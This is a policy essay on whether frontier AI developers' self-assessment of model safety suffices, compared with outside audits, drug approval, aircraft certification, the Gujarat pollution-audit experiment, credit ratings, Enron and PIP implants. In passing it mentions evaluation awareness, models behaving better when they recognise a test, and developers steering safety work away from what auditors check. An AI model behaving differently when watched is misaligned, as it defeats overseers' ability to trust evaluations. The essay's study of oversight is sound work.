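# Independent audit versus self-assessment of AI safety: what drug approval and aircraft certification can and cannot teach

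## Who checks the safety of AI models, and what an audit is

The companies that build the most capable AI models test them for danger themselves and decide when each one is safe enough to release. Outsiders also test some of the models, including government institutes in Britain and the United States and non-profit groups such as METR. In December 2026, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) describes the pledge as voluntary.

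Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at one year behind the best model, so today's frontier models will leave the category as newer ones overtake them. A frontier model's developer is the company that trains it and usually sells access to it. Worries about these models range from criminals using them to break into computer networks to the models doing things their developers never intended. People disagree about whether a developer's own assessment of such risks is enough.

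Many people who think self-assessment isn't enough point to medicine and aviation, where a company needs outside approval to sell a new drug or airliner. But the companies in both industries do most of the testing themselves. Drug makers run their own clinical trials. Aircraft makers' own staff make many of the findings that go into a certificate, acting on the regulator's behalf under an arrangement called delegation. In both cases, outsiders check the company's work and can block the product. So anyone who cites either industry as an argument against self-assessment still has to say which part of the arrangement should apply to AI.

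### How a developer judges its own model

Self-assessment means a developer's own testing and judgement of whether its model is safe enough. The developer first publishes a safety framework, which sets out the risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. It crosses the last if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible reason. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm,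 and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm, and also needs safeguards during development.

The developer writes these thresholds and can rewrite them. By July 2026 Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy in under three years. An earlier version committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models at an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic has since dropped that commitment, arguing that if one careful company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That argument may be convincing, but Anthropic itself decided that it justified the change.

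The tests come next, and they fall roughly into two groups. Capability tests measure what the model could do when someone tries to get the most out of it. Safeguard tests check whether its protections hold when someone tries to get past them. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic also tested honesty, capacity for sabotage, and evaluation awareness, which is a model's tendency to recognise that it is being tested.

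The results of a safety test depend heavily on how hard the testers try. In a review of its policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model write out its reasoning or taking the best of several attempts. Leaving these out can make a model look weaker than it is. One round of testing had also finished three days after its three-month interval ended. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval to six months so that its testers would not have to rush. These decisions may well have been reasonable, but the same company ran the tests, found the faults, judged how serious they were and changed the rule. Such judgments are also getting harder. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for automated AI research now required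 "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

At Anthropic, internal experts draft a risk report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what to deploy. They then inform the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the trust have to give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes its Safety Advisory Group as a group of company leaders who recommend safeguards. Management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

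Self-assessment can produce unwelcome answers. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this conclusion on several days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. The announcement is evidence that a company assessing its own models won't always pass them, but it is weak evidence, because news that a coming model is extraordinarily capable is also good publicity.

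The last step is the system card, in which the developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards and gives its own verdict. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company reasons from its earlier assessment that Claude Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk (roughly, the risk that a model acts on aims its makers did not intend). It says that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5 and that tests found no new concerning alignment properties. A card can also cover more than one form of a model. Anthropic released one model both as Claude Fable 5.1, with safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, and as Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. Anyone who judges a model safe therefore has to specify which safeguards come with it.

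### Evaluation, verification, audit, certification, approval

People call almost any outside look at a model an "audit", so it helps to separate five activities. In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model called Heron and claims in its system card that the model will not help a novice grow a dangerous virus, because a filter screens every conversation.

An evaluation is a test that measures what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, a tester sends Heron 1,000 disguised requests for help with the virus and gets a useful answer to 12 of them. Deciding whether 12 is too many is a separate step. Verification means confirming whether one specific claim is true, such as by going through the server logs to see whether the filter screened every conversation in March. An audit is a broader, systematic check of a developer's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria,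 based on evidence. Heron's auditor might use the developer's own safety framework as the criteria, read the test records and the minutes of the release meeting, interview staff, and then report where the company fell short and how confident the auditor is in those findings.

Certification is a formal finding that a product or organisation meets a standard. A certifier would check Heron against a published list of requirements and issue or refuse a certificate. Under approval regulation, a regulator requires tests and may forbid the product based on the results, so Heron could not be sold until the regulator agreed.

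Any of the five can happen without the others. If the claims in Heron's card are trivial enough, they could all be true and the model could still be dangerous. Brundage and colleagues give "we thought about safety before deploying this system" as an example of a claim that there is little value in verifying. Heron could do badly in an audit and stay on sale. A regulator could also approve Heron without running any tests, by scrutinising the developer's tests instead.

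Brundage and colleagues want to reserve the phrase "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous checks by outsiders who have deep, secure access to non-public information. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade how much confidence an audit gives. They place the best current practice at the first level. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company, which they think nobody can yet do. They say that frontier AI auditing in the full sense did not exist in December 2025, but they also count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest level, so the boundary of the term is somewhat unclear. Some of the proposal's 48 authors work for organisations that test AI systems as a business and would presumably get some of the new work. That is a reason for caution about their argument for more auditing, but not for rejecting their definitions.

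An auditor also needs criteria to audit against. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), lists questions an AI audit should answer, including whether the system suits its intended use, whether its controls work as claimed, and whether someone with real power who did not build the system reviewed it internally. One respondent had told NTIA that audits should stay close to a yes-or-no inquiry if auditors could be liable for false assurance. NTIA accepted that, without agreed standards, an audit may have to weigh many factors instead. In that case, the auditor has to disclose the scope and method so that readers can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. The White House wording in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* could describe either, since it has the six companies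 hiring "an external auditor to monitor model safety".

### First, second and third parties

Checks of any kind can be classified by who does them. In a first-party check, the maker examines its own product. In a second-party check, the examiner has a stake as a customer or partner, as when a bank tests Heron before buying access to it. In a third-party check, the examiner is neither the maker nor a customer or partner. A third-party assessor of AI is a person or organization outside the developer that tests its models or checks its claims.

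The categories blur in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic have run safety tests on each other's models, and a direct competitor is outside the company without being disinterested. Many outside evaluators depend on the developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, as Brundage and colleagues point out. An aircraft engineer who makes findings under delegation draws a salary from the first party while acting for the third. The label "independent" on its own settles little, and four more specific questions do better at telling one regime from another:

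1. Who runs the tests?
2. Who chooses and pays the checker?
3. What may the checker see?
4. Who can stop the product?

Anthropic's own staff run most of the tests and write its risk reports. Its policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Reviewers may hold no financial interest in the company, and Anthropic says it will avoid teams whose revenue depends entirely on it and similar firms. These limits on financial ties address the weakness of "auditee pays" arrangements, in which the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, but Anthropic still selects the reviewers, subject to the trust's approval.

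On the third question, the policy is fairly generous. Reviewers see the report with almost nothing blacked out and may publish what they like about it, apart from confidential details. But this does not entitle them to inspect the model itself. Specialists distinguish black-box access, where the checker sends the model prompts and reads the replies, from white-box access, where the checker can examine the model's internal numbers and training data. Gray-box access lies between them and may include the model's written-out reasoning. Most outside evaluators had only black-box access at the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues.

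The fourth question has the plainest answer, which is that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The reviewers can object in public, and that may carry weight, but they ordinarily receive the report at about the same time as the board, after those two have approved it. Drug and aircraft companies also do much of their own testing, so the three industries look more alike on the first question than the usual argument suggests, but they differ far more over who can refuse approval.

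### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can explain why a developer might go easy on itself, and under what assumptions an outsider would do better, but not how large either effect is. Measuring that requires field experiments, in which researchers change how some firms' auditors are selected and paid, leave the other firms alone, and compare the results. These experiments are the best evidence on cause and effect, but the firms in them were polluting factories, and smoke is easier to measure than the danger of an AI model.

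Drug approval and aircraft certification have decades of records, including records of disasters. These are good evidence of how safety checks work and how they fail, but weaker evidence of how much harm the checks prevented, because there is no record of the same industry in the same years without a regulator.

Outside evaluations of frontier models are direct evidence about AI. If an outsider finds a serious problem that the developer missed, that supports outside testing. A clean result is harder to interpret, because a tester with poor access would also have found nothing. This is why it matters to test the audit methods too. If researchers plant a known flaw in a model and skilled auditors fail to find it, making the auditors more independent won't help. Laws and agreements show what developers have to do and by what date, but not whether the required checks would catch a dangerous model.

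## The theoretical case for outside checks and the case for self-assessment

A developer that releases a model collects the revenue, but other people bear much of the harm if something goes wrong. Much of the theoretical case for outside checks follows from this. Suppose that releasing Heron, the hypothetical model from before, would gain $200 million for the developer and the same for society as a whole. Heron may have a serious flaw, which would cost society $10 billion, of which the developer would bear $1 billion in lawsuits and lost customers.

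The developer comes out ahead on average if the chance of a flaw, multiplied by $1 billion, is less than $200 million. So it will release Heron at any chance below 20%. For society the multiplier is $10 billion, so a release is beneficial on average only if the chance is below 2%. If the chance is 5%, the developer has an expected gain of $150 million and society has an expected loss of $300 million.

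Nobody in this example has lied or made a mistake. The developer could publish the 5% figure in Heron's system card and still want to release it. Better self-assessment therefore wouldn't help. Changing the outcome would require either giving the developer more to lose or giving someone else a say in the decision.

Liability is the obvious way to make the developer stand to lose more. If courts made it pay the full $10 billion, its threshold would drop to society's 2%. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) shows that full liability works this way when a good product brings no benefits beyond what the firm earns. When other people share the benefits, full liability makes the firm too cautious. If society gained $1 billion from Heron and the developer still gained only $200 million, society would want Heron released at any chance of disaster below 10%, but a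 fully liable developer would refuse at anything above 2%. Companies also can't pay out more than they have, so liability works worst for the largest disasters.

### Bias, groupthink and buyers who cannot tell

The developer's 5% estimate may also be wrong. Brundage and colleagues, who make the fullest recent case for outside checks, describe a conflict of interest in which the people who judge whether a model is safe work for the company that wants to release it, and may come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. Groupthink can distort the estimate even when no money is at stake, because members of a close-knit team keep their doubts to themselves and explain away warnings together.

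A developer could address the groupthink worry by having a separate internal team challenge the first one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' own industry body, allows for internal assessors who are sufficiently independent of the teams that ran the original tests. A second team may well help with groupthink, but it helps less with the conflict of interest because both teams have the same employer.

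Outside auditors can also have conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues want mostly private auditors, overseen by government, because they think governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts and to keep up with the industry. They also don't want one institution to control all AI oversight. But private auditors need clients, and under "auditee pays" arrangements the developer pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please it. Field experiments in other industries have measured this effect.

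Another argument for outside auditors is that they can learn from several companies at once. An auditor who sees the same fault at two developers can warn a third, and can use lessons from the most advanced models to prepare tests for models that will catch up later. Developers could share some of these lessons directly, but a company has little reason to tell its competitors about an embarrassing near miss. An auditor who works with rival companies might, however, also pass secrets between them.

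In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how a used-car market can become a "market for lemons". Sellers know which cars are bad but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that suits an average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, and as they leave the market, the average car gets worse and the price falls again. Brundage and colleagues see a similar danger in AI, because customers can't tell a careful developer that spends more on safety from a careless one that makes the same claims for less. A credible audit would let the careful developer prove its claims and win business with them.

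The gap in this argument is that buyers will mostly pay to avoid harm to themselves. A bank that wants to use Heron cares whether the model leaks customer records, but it has much less reason to care whether the model helps a stranger grow a virus. Audits that satisfy buyers could therefore miss the harm that makes outside checks most necessary. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits for different purposes have to meet different demands, which is one reason they propose several assurance levels.

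### What a good audit and a lenient one would change

Suppose an auditor catches 80% of flawed models but also wrongly fails 10% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 models like Heron, 50 have the flaw and 950 don't. The auditor fails 40 of the flawed models and passes the other 10, along with 855 of the sound ones. So 10 of the 865 models that pass are flawed, or 1.2%, which is low enough that society should be happy to see a model released once it passes.

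A lenient auditor who catches only 40% of flaws, with the same rate of false alarms, passes 30 flawed models along with the 855 sound ones. A model that passes then has a 3.4% chance of being flawed. This is lower than the 5% chance before the audit, so the pass provides some information, but it is still above the 2% limit for release. With these numbers, an auditor has to catch about 65% of flaws for a pass to justify release.

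| | No audit | Auditor catches 80% | Auditor catches 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flaw after a pass | 5% (untested) | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| Chance of a flaw after a fail | – | 30% | 17% |
| Developer's expected gain | $150 million | $163 million | $147 million |
| Society's expected gain | −$300 million | $73 million | −$123 million |

The last two rows assume that the developer releases every model that passes the audit and none that fails, and they exclude the cost of the audit. Without an audit, the developer releases every model.

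A model that fails the stricter audit has a 30% chance of a flaw. This is above the developer's own 20% threshold, so a developer that trusted the result would hold the model back voluntarily. A model that fails the lenient audit has only a 17% chance of a flaw, so the developer would still want to release it. The lenient audit therefore affects the release only if someone else can block it.

The developer also has too little reason to buy the stricter audit. It will pay at most $13 million, the amount the audit adds to its expected gain, but the audit is worth $373 million to society compared with releasing every model untested.

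Defenders of self-assessment can fairly object that a weak audit may do more harm than no audit, because it can lend credibility to a bad system. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a paper about software that interprets DNA evidence, calls this "audit washing". The paper also cites research on a New York City law on AI hiring tools, under which an audit might meet the legal requirements and still be an incomplete check for bias. The auditing standard can contribute to the problem if an auditor can comply with it without achieving what its creators wanted.

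Whether Heron's lenient audit does harm depends on what would have happened without it. If a cautious regulator would have blocked the release but now allows it if Heron passes, the audit raises society's expected loss from zero to $123 million. If the developer would have released Heron anyway, and a fail can now stop it, the audit cuts the expected loss from $300 million to $123 million.

Developers can also adapt to an audit. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) models a developer that knows which measures of harm the auditor will follow up least. The developer has a reason to shift its safety work away from the harms those measures cover and let them increase. An auditor that catches 80% of flaws at first might catch far fewer once developers learn where it looks.

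Brundage and colleagues would let auditors set their own criteria and protect those criteria from gaming. They would also have auditors state the assurance level in each report. But they acknowledge that the public tends to think a financial audit rules out fraud, when auditors promise much less. Stating the assurance level may not be enough to prevent a similar misunderstanding of AI audits.

### The case for leaving the judgment with the developer

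Developers know their own models best. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but can't replace it. To repeat a developer's test properly, an outsider may need a nearly identical copy of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, some of which the company may not be able to share safely. Few people can both bring out a model's full capabilities and judge, for example, whether its biology advice is dangerous.

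These are good reasons for developers to keep running tests, as drug makers do, but weaker reasons for giving them the final word. The forum's own report says that repeating tests often reveals small but important problems, including mistakes in how the developer ran the original tests. If outsiders know too little, the developer could also share more information with them.

Delay is a more serious objection, at least to approval before release. The essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the heart drug propranolol three years after Europe did, and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure. According to the essay, delays to beta blockers, the family of drugs that includes propranolol, caused thousands of deaths a year. It adds that AI models often last only 10 to 15 months, so even a short delay could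 use up much of a model's useful life.

The death toll is less certain than the essay suggests. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting (2007) discuss an estimate that the late arrival of one beta blocker caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. They call the estimate plausible, but say that it wasn't based on a rigorous statistical method and that they knew of no study that had confirmed it.

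The essay's point about incentives doesn't depend on that number. Officials get blamed for approving something harmful, but hardly anyone notices the people who would have benefited from a product they held up. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator whom others will judge after the fact, and finds that it limits or delays approvals even when it isn't waiting for new information. So a real regulator might not use society's 2% threshold for Heron. If it insisted on 0.5%, it would block the model even after the stricter auditor passed it, and society would lose the $73 million.

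These worries apply much more to a regulator with a veto than to an auditor who only publishes a report, and the essay supports voluntary testing. Auditors can also do some of their work at times other than just before a release. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-changing features such as a company's governance and safety culture on a regular schedule, with extra reviews for new models or serious incidents.

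The size of the danger matters too. In Heron's case, holding back sound models costs society an average of $19 million per model, while catching flawed ones saves $392 million. The false alarms would cost more than the audit saves only if fewer than about one model in 400 had the flaw. People who think catastrophic flaws are that rare can reasonably oppose mandatory audits, even if they accept the rest of the example.

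Outside access also creates a risk of theft. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that outsiders need to see inside general-purpose models, but warn that remote testing could expose those models to hackers, including government hackers. They recommend secure enclaves (isolated hardware that protects data while a computer is using it), strict rules for work on the developer's premises, and legal agreements. They prefer on-site work but consider it currently unfeasible.

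Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they hire to break into their systems. That precedent is only partly reassuring, since a thief could run a stolen model without its safeguards. But many checks don't require giving the auditor a copy of the model, and an auditor who finds a flaw in the developer's security could make theft less likely overall.

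The last main objection is that audits favour big companies. Large developers can afford lawyers and compliance staff, and can survive a delay that would ruin a startup. Carpenter and Ting's model partly supports this. When firms submit products after little testing, the regulator's mistaken rejections fall mostly on smaller firms, whose testing costs are higher, but the pattern reverses after longer testing.

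Applying the rules only to frontier developers would limit the burden. Brundage and colleagues propose this and also focus on models that developers keep closed, which spares most startups and open-source projects. Leaving audits voluntary puts careful companies at a financial disadvantage, because they pay for audits that careless companies skip.

### How a veto changes what firms test

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) summarize a central result from formal models of approval regulation. A regulator usually has a higher bar for a product than the firm does, so its power to reject the product gives the firm a reason to test more than it otherwise would.

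*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) shows how this works, and when it doesn't. In the model, a product is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. An evaluator, such as a regulator, gains *G* from approving a good product and loses *L* from approving a bad one. If *q* is the probability that the product is good, the evaluator breaks even when *q* × *G* = (1 − *q*) × *L*. For Heron, *G* is $200 million and *L* is $9.8 billion (the $10 billion harm minus the $200 million gain), so the evaluator breaks even when *q* is 98%, which matches society's threshold of a 2% chance that the product is bad.

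The firm earns a fixed amount from approval whether the product is good or bad, and it pays for all the research, so it does research only to persuade the evaluator. Each result is public and moves *q* up or down. The firm stops when *q* is high enough to win approval, or so low that further tests aren't worth their cost. Henry and colleagues find that an unregulated firm of this kind, with nobody to persuade, releases its product immediately without doing any research.

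If the firm can ask for approval only once and the evaluator has to answer yes or no, the firm tests until *q* reaches the break-even point, then applies. If the evaluator can instead ask for more evidence, it will require a higher *q*. Approval at the break-even point has no net benefit for the evaluator on average, so it loses nothing by waiting, and the firm pays for the extra tests. Promising products therefore get more testing. But because approval now requires more evidence, the firm gives up sooner on doubtful products, including some that would have turned out to be good.

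An evaluator that can commit to a standard in advance does better by setting it lower than it otherwise would. The lower standard keeps the firm researching for longer, and both sides benefit. If research is free and delay does no harm, this arrangement gives the best possible outcome for society. If research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, Henry and Ottaviani find that society does better under the regime where the firm applies once, which they call giving authority to the firm.

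That result supports self-assessment less than it seems to, because even when the firm has authority in this sense, the evaluator can still refuse the product. In the early days of drug regulation, the evaluators were patients and their doctors, who could decline to use a drug if the evidence was poor. Someone who catches a virus made with Heron's help had no chance to refuse Heron.

Carpenter and Ting's model adds that the firm starts out knowing more than the regulator. The firm can run up to two public tests, each of which the product passes or fails. A better product needs one success to meet the regulator's standard, and a worse one needs two. When the regulator sees a single success, it often can't tell which kind of product it is. If it approved every such product, more firms with worse products would apply. So it approves only some, and it ends up approving some products that fall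 short of the standard and rejecting some that meet it. The veto keeps out the worst products but not those just below the standard. These mistakes would disappear if the regulator had the firm's private information and could run its own tests, which is an argument for giving outsiders deep access as well as a veto.

All of this depends on several assumptions. The regulator has to want more safety than the firm does, or its veto won't change anything. It also has to see every test, or the firm could run ten and report the best one. Carpenter and Ezell note that in the models every test is visible to the regulator, at a known cost. Henry and Ottaviani also assume that the firm reports its results truthfully.

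The tests have to be informative. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, assume experiments that are "observable, unbiased and non-anticipable", and a model that behaves better when it recognises a test would break that assumption. The firm must also need approval to profit. A developer that can use an unapproved model for its own research has less to lose from a refusal. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets all the conditions that make drug approval workable.

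### What theory leaves open

The models assume that firms and regulators read the evidence correctly, so we can't use them to estimate how biased self-assessment is in practice. Even a developer that gave full weight to the $10 billion would wrongly release Heron if its testers put the chance of a flaw at 1% when it was really 5%. Conflicts of interest and groupthink are reasons to expect testers to underestimate risks. Fear of lawsuits or of a public disaster could have the opposite effect, and a company might be badly biased about some risks and careful about others.

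Auditors' quality is just as uncertain, and independence doesn't guarantee it. In Heron's case, a pass justifies a release if the auditor catches 70% of flaws, but not if the auditor catches 60%. Nobody can work out from incentives alone which figure is closer to what real auditors achieve.

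## What experiments show about auditors chosen and paid by the companies they check

In most industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, a state in western India, and reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

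### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Under the usual arrangement, each plant in the study hired a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the regulator. The system had strict safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certificate.

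Nobody involved trusted the audit results. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors evidently did not take all the readings. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

The study covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. In 2009 the researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new arrangement.

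| | Usual arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees on average |
| Re-checks | None expected | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | From the second year |

Staff from engineering colleges did the re-checks, usually within a couple of weeks, by measuring the same pollutants in the same places at the plant. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-checked some plants that were under the usual arrangement, without warning their auditors, so that the researchers could compare the two groups.

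Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, while the re-checks found only 56% within it. The false readings tended to fall just under the limit, where a plant attracts less attention than it would if it looked spotless. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the re-checks found only 19% in that range.

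The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors working under it reported 86% as many violations as the re-checks found, compared with 35% under the usual arrangement. In the Heron example, an auditor had to catch about 65% of flaws before a pass could justify a release. The figures for AI auditors could be very different, but in Gujarat changing the terms of the job was enough to move auditors from below that threshold to above it.

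Some audit firms worked in both groups at once (15 of the 34 firms in the second year), and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new arrangement than under the old one. Better auditors therefore don't explain the difference between the groups.

Plants under the new arrangement then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution accounted for most of the drop, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits the way the regulator used its powers, which gave the dirtiest plants the most to fear from honest reports. When it acted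 against readings up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in under 10% of cases, but for readings over ten times the limit it did so in more than 70%.

Duflo and colleagues put the gross cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, though they call these numbers tentative. They also can't say which of the changes made the difference, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers had not randomised that step. They argue that the changes work only in combination. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and take a bribe as well. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in clients even with re-checks.

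Gujarat already certified auditors, limited repeat audits and threatened to withdraw certificates, and the experiment shows that these safeguards were not enough. Whether taking the payment out of the company's hands would be enough by itself remains untested. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the re-checkers might have started colluding with the auditors over a longer period. In 2015 the state adopted the main changes, and software now assigns auditors at random, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie's *Improved Gujarat’s third-party environmental audit norms* adds that the new scheme includes a set fee and re-checks.

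### When bond issuers began to pay for their ratings

Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay for these ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. For four years, the same bond could have one rating paid for by its issuer and another paid for by investors. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this overlap as a natural experiment.

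Jiang and colleagues looked at corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P switched to charging issuers for ratings, it rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. Afterwards its ratings rose until the two no longer differed. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. The researchers estimate that this saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest, in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, or the issuer had more to gain from a better rating.

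Because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, a general change in the bond market can't explain the result. Another change S&P made in 1974 might explain it, but only if it affected the same selection of bonds. The study also doesn't establish which ratings were more accurate. S&P may have been too harsh while investors were paying, and the switch may have corrected that.

The effect is far smaller than in Gujarat. One likely reason is that both agencies published their ratings, so anyone could compare them, and a default embarrasses an agency that rated the bond highly. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in concentrated markets have more reputation to lose, but they think recent American history shows that concern for reputation isn't reliable protection without a regulator.

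Investors who pay for ratings can bias them too. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors face rules that make low-rated bonds costly to hold, so a generous rating lets them earn more without breaking the rules. Research described in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) also found signs that ratings lean towards the positions of the agency's clients, but less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors who scrutinise the ratings.

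The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, goes further and argues that ratings are less biased when issuers pay for them. It points out that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis, those with better ratings defaulted less often. This is a fairly weak defence, because an agency can rank securities correctly and still rate all of them too highly.

### Enron and the PIP breast implants

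Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron while Enron hid debts in partnerships outside its main accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other services. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's experts, objected to some of the accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the work. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen collapsed the following year. Andersen's reputation was worth far more than any one client, but the risk of losing it didn't prevent the audit failure. This one case can't establish that the fees caused the failure, since plenty of companies bought consulting from their auditors without collapsing.

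Listed US companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 sharply restricted the other services an auditor may sell to a company it audits. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* says this part of the system seems to be working so far. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that decides who may audit listed companies, inspects auditors' work and can fine them. Three former heads of the US securities regulator also wanted companies to have to change audit firms regularly, but Congress didn't require it.

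Inspections by the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) seem to have helped. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux studied auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, comparing those the board could inspect with those in countries that kept its inspectors out. The auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), Gipper, Leuz and Maffett found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings news after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Neither study is a randomised experiment, and countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways.

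European rules let makers of medical devices choose and pay the private body that certifies them. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) used the German firm TÜV Rheinland. For years PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical grade, and as many as 400,000 women received its implants. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, but didn't examine the company's business records or have any implants tested. French government inspectors found the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

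A certifier paid by someone other than PIP might have been more suspicious, but it would still have missed the fraud if it had only made announced visits and read the documents PIP showed it. An unannounced visit or a laboratory test of a few implants would have been more likely to reveal it. In 2017 the European Union made unannounced visits compulsory at least once every five years. Plants in Gujarat also knew the date of the auditor's visit and could run their filters just for that day, and none of the reforms there changed this.

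### What carries over to AI assessors

AI developers choose their assessors and negotiate the terms of each assessment, much as the plants in Gujarat did. But the plants had to be audited, whereas an AI developer can usually decline an assessment or stop inviting an assessor who embarrassed it. The dependence on developers' goodwill that Brundage and colleagues describe therefore affects even METR, which says it takes no money from frontier developers (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*).

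The size of the bias in Gujarat probably doesn't carry over to AI. Many auditors there seem to have made up readings for a low fee, in reports that hardly anyone read. AI assessors often publish under their own names and tend to recruit people who worry about the technology. They would more likely be lenient by narrowing the scope or softening the wording of their conclusions. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a firm that agrees to a narrow set of tests and then issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. If the firm also helped design the controls it is testing, it has much the same conflict as Andersen. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in stricter rules about who may do this work, but the problem she describes is real.

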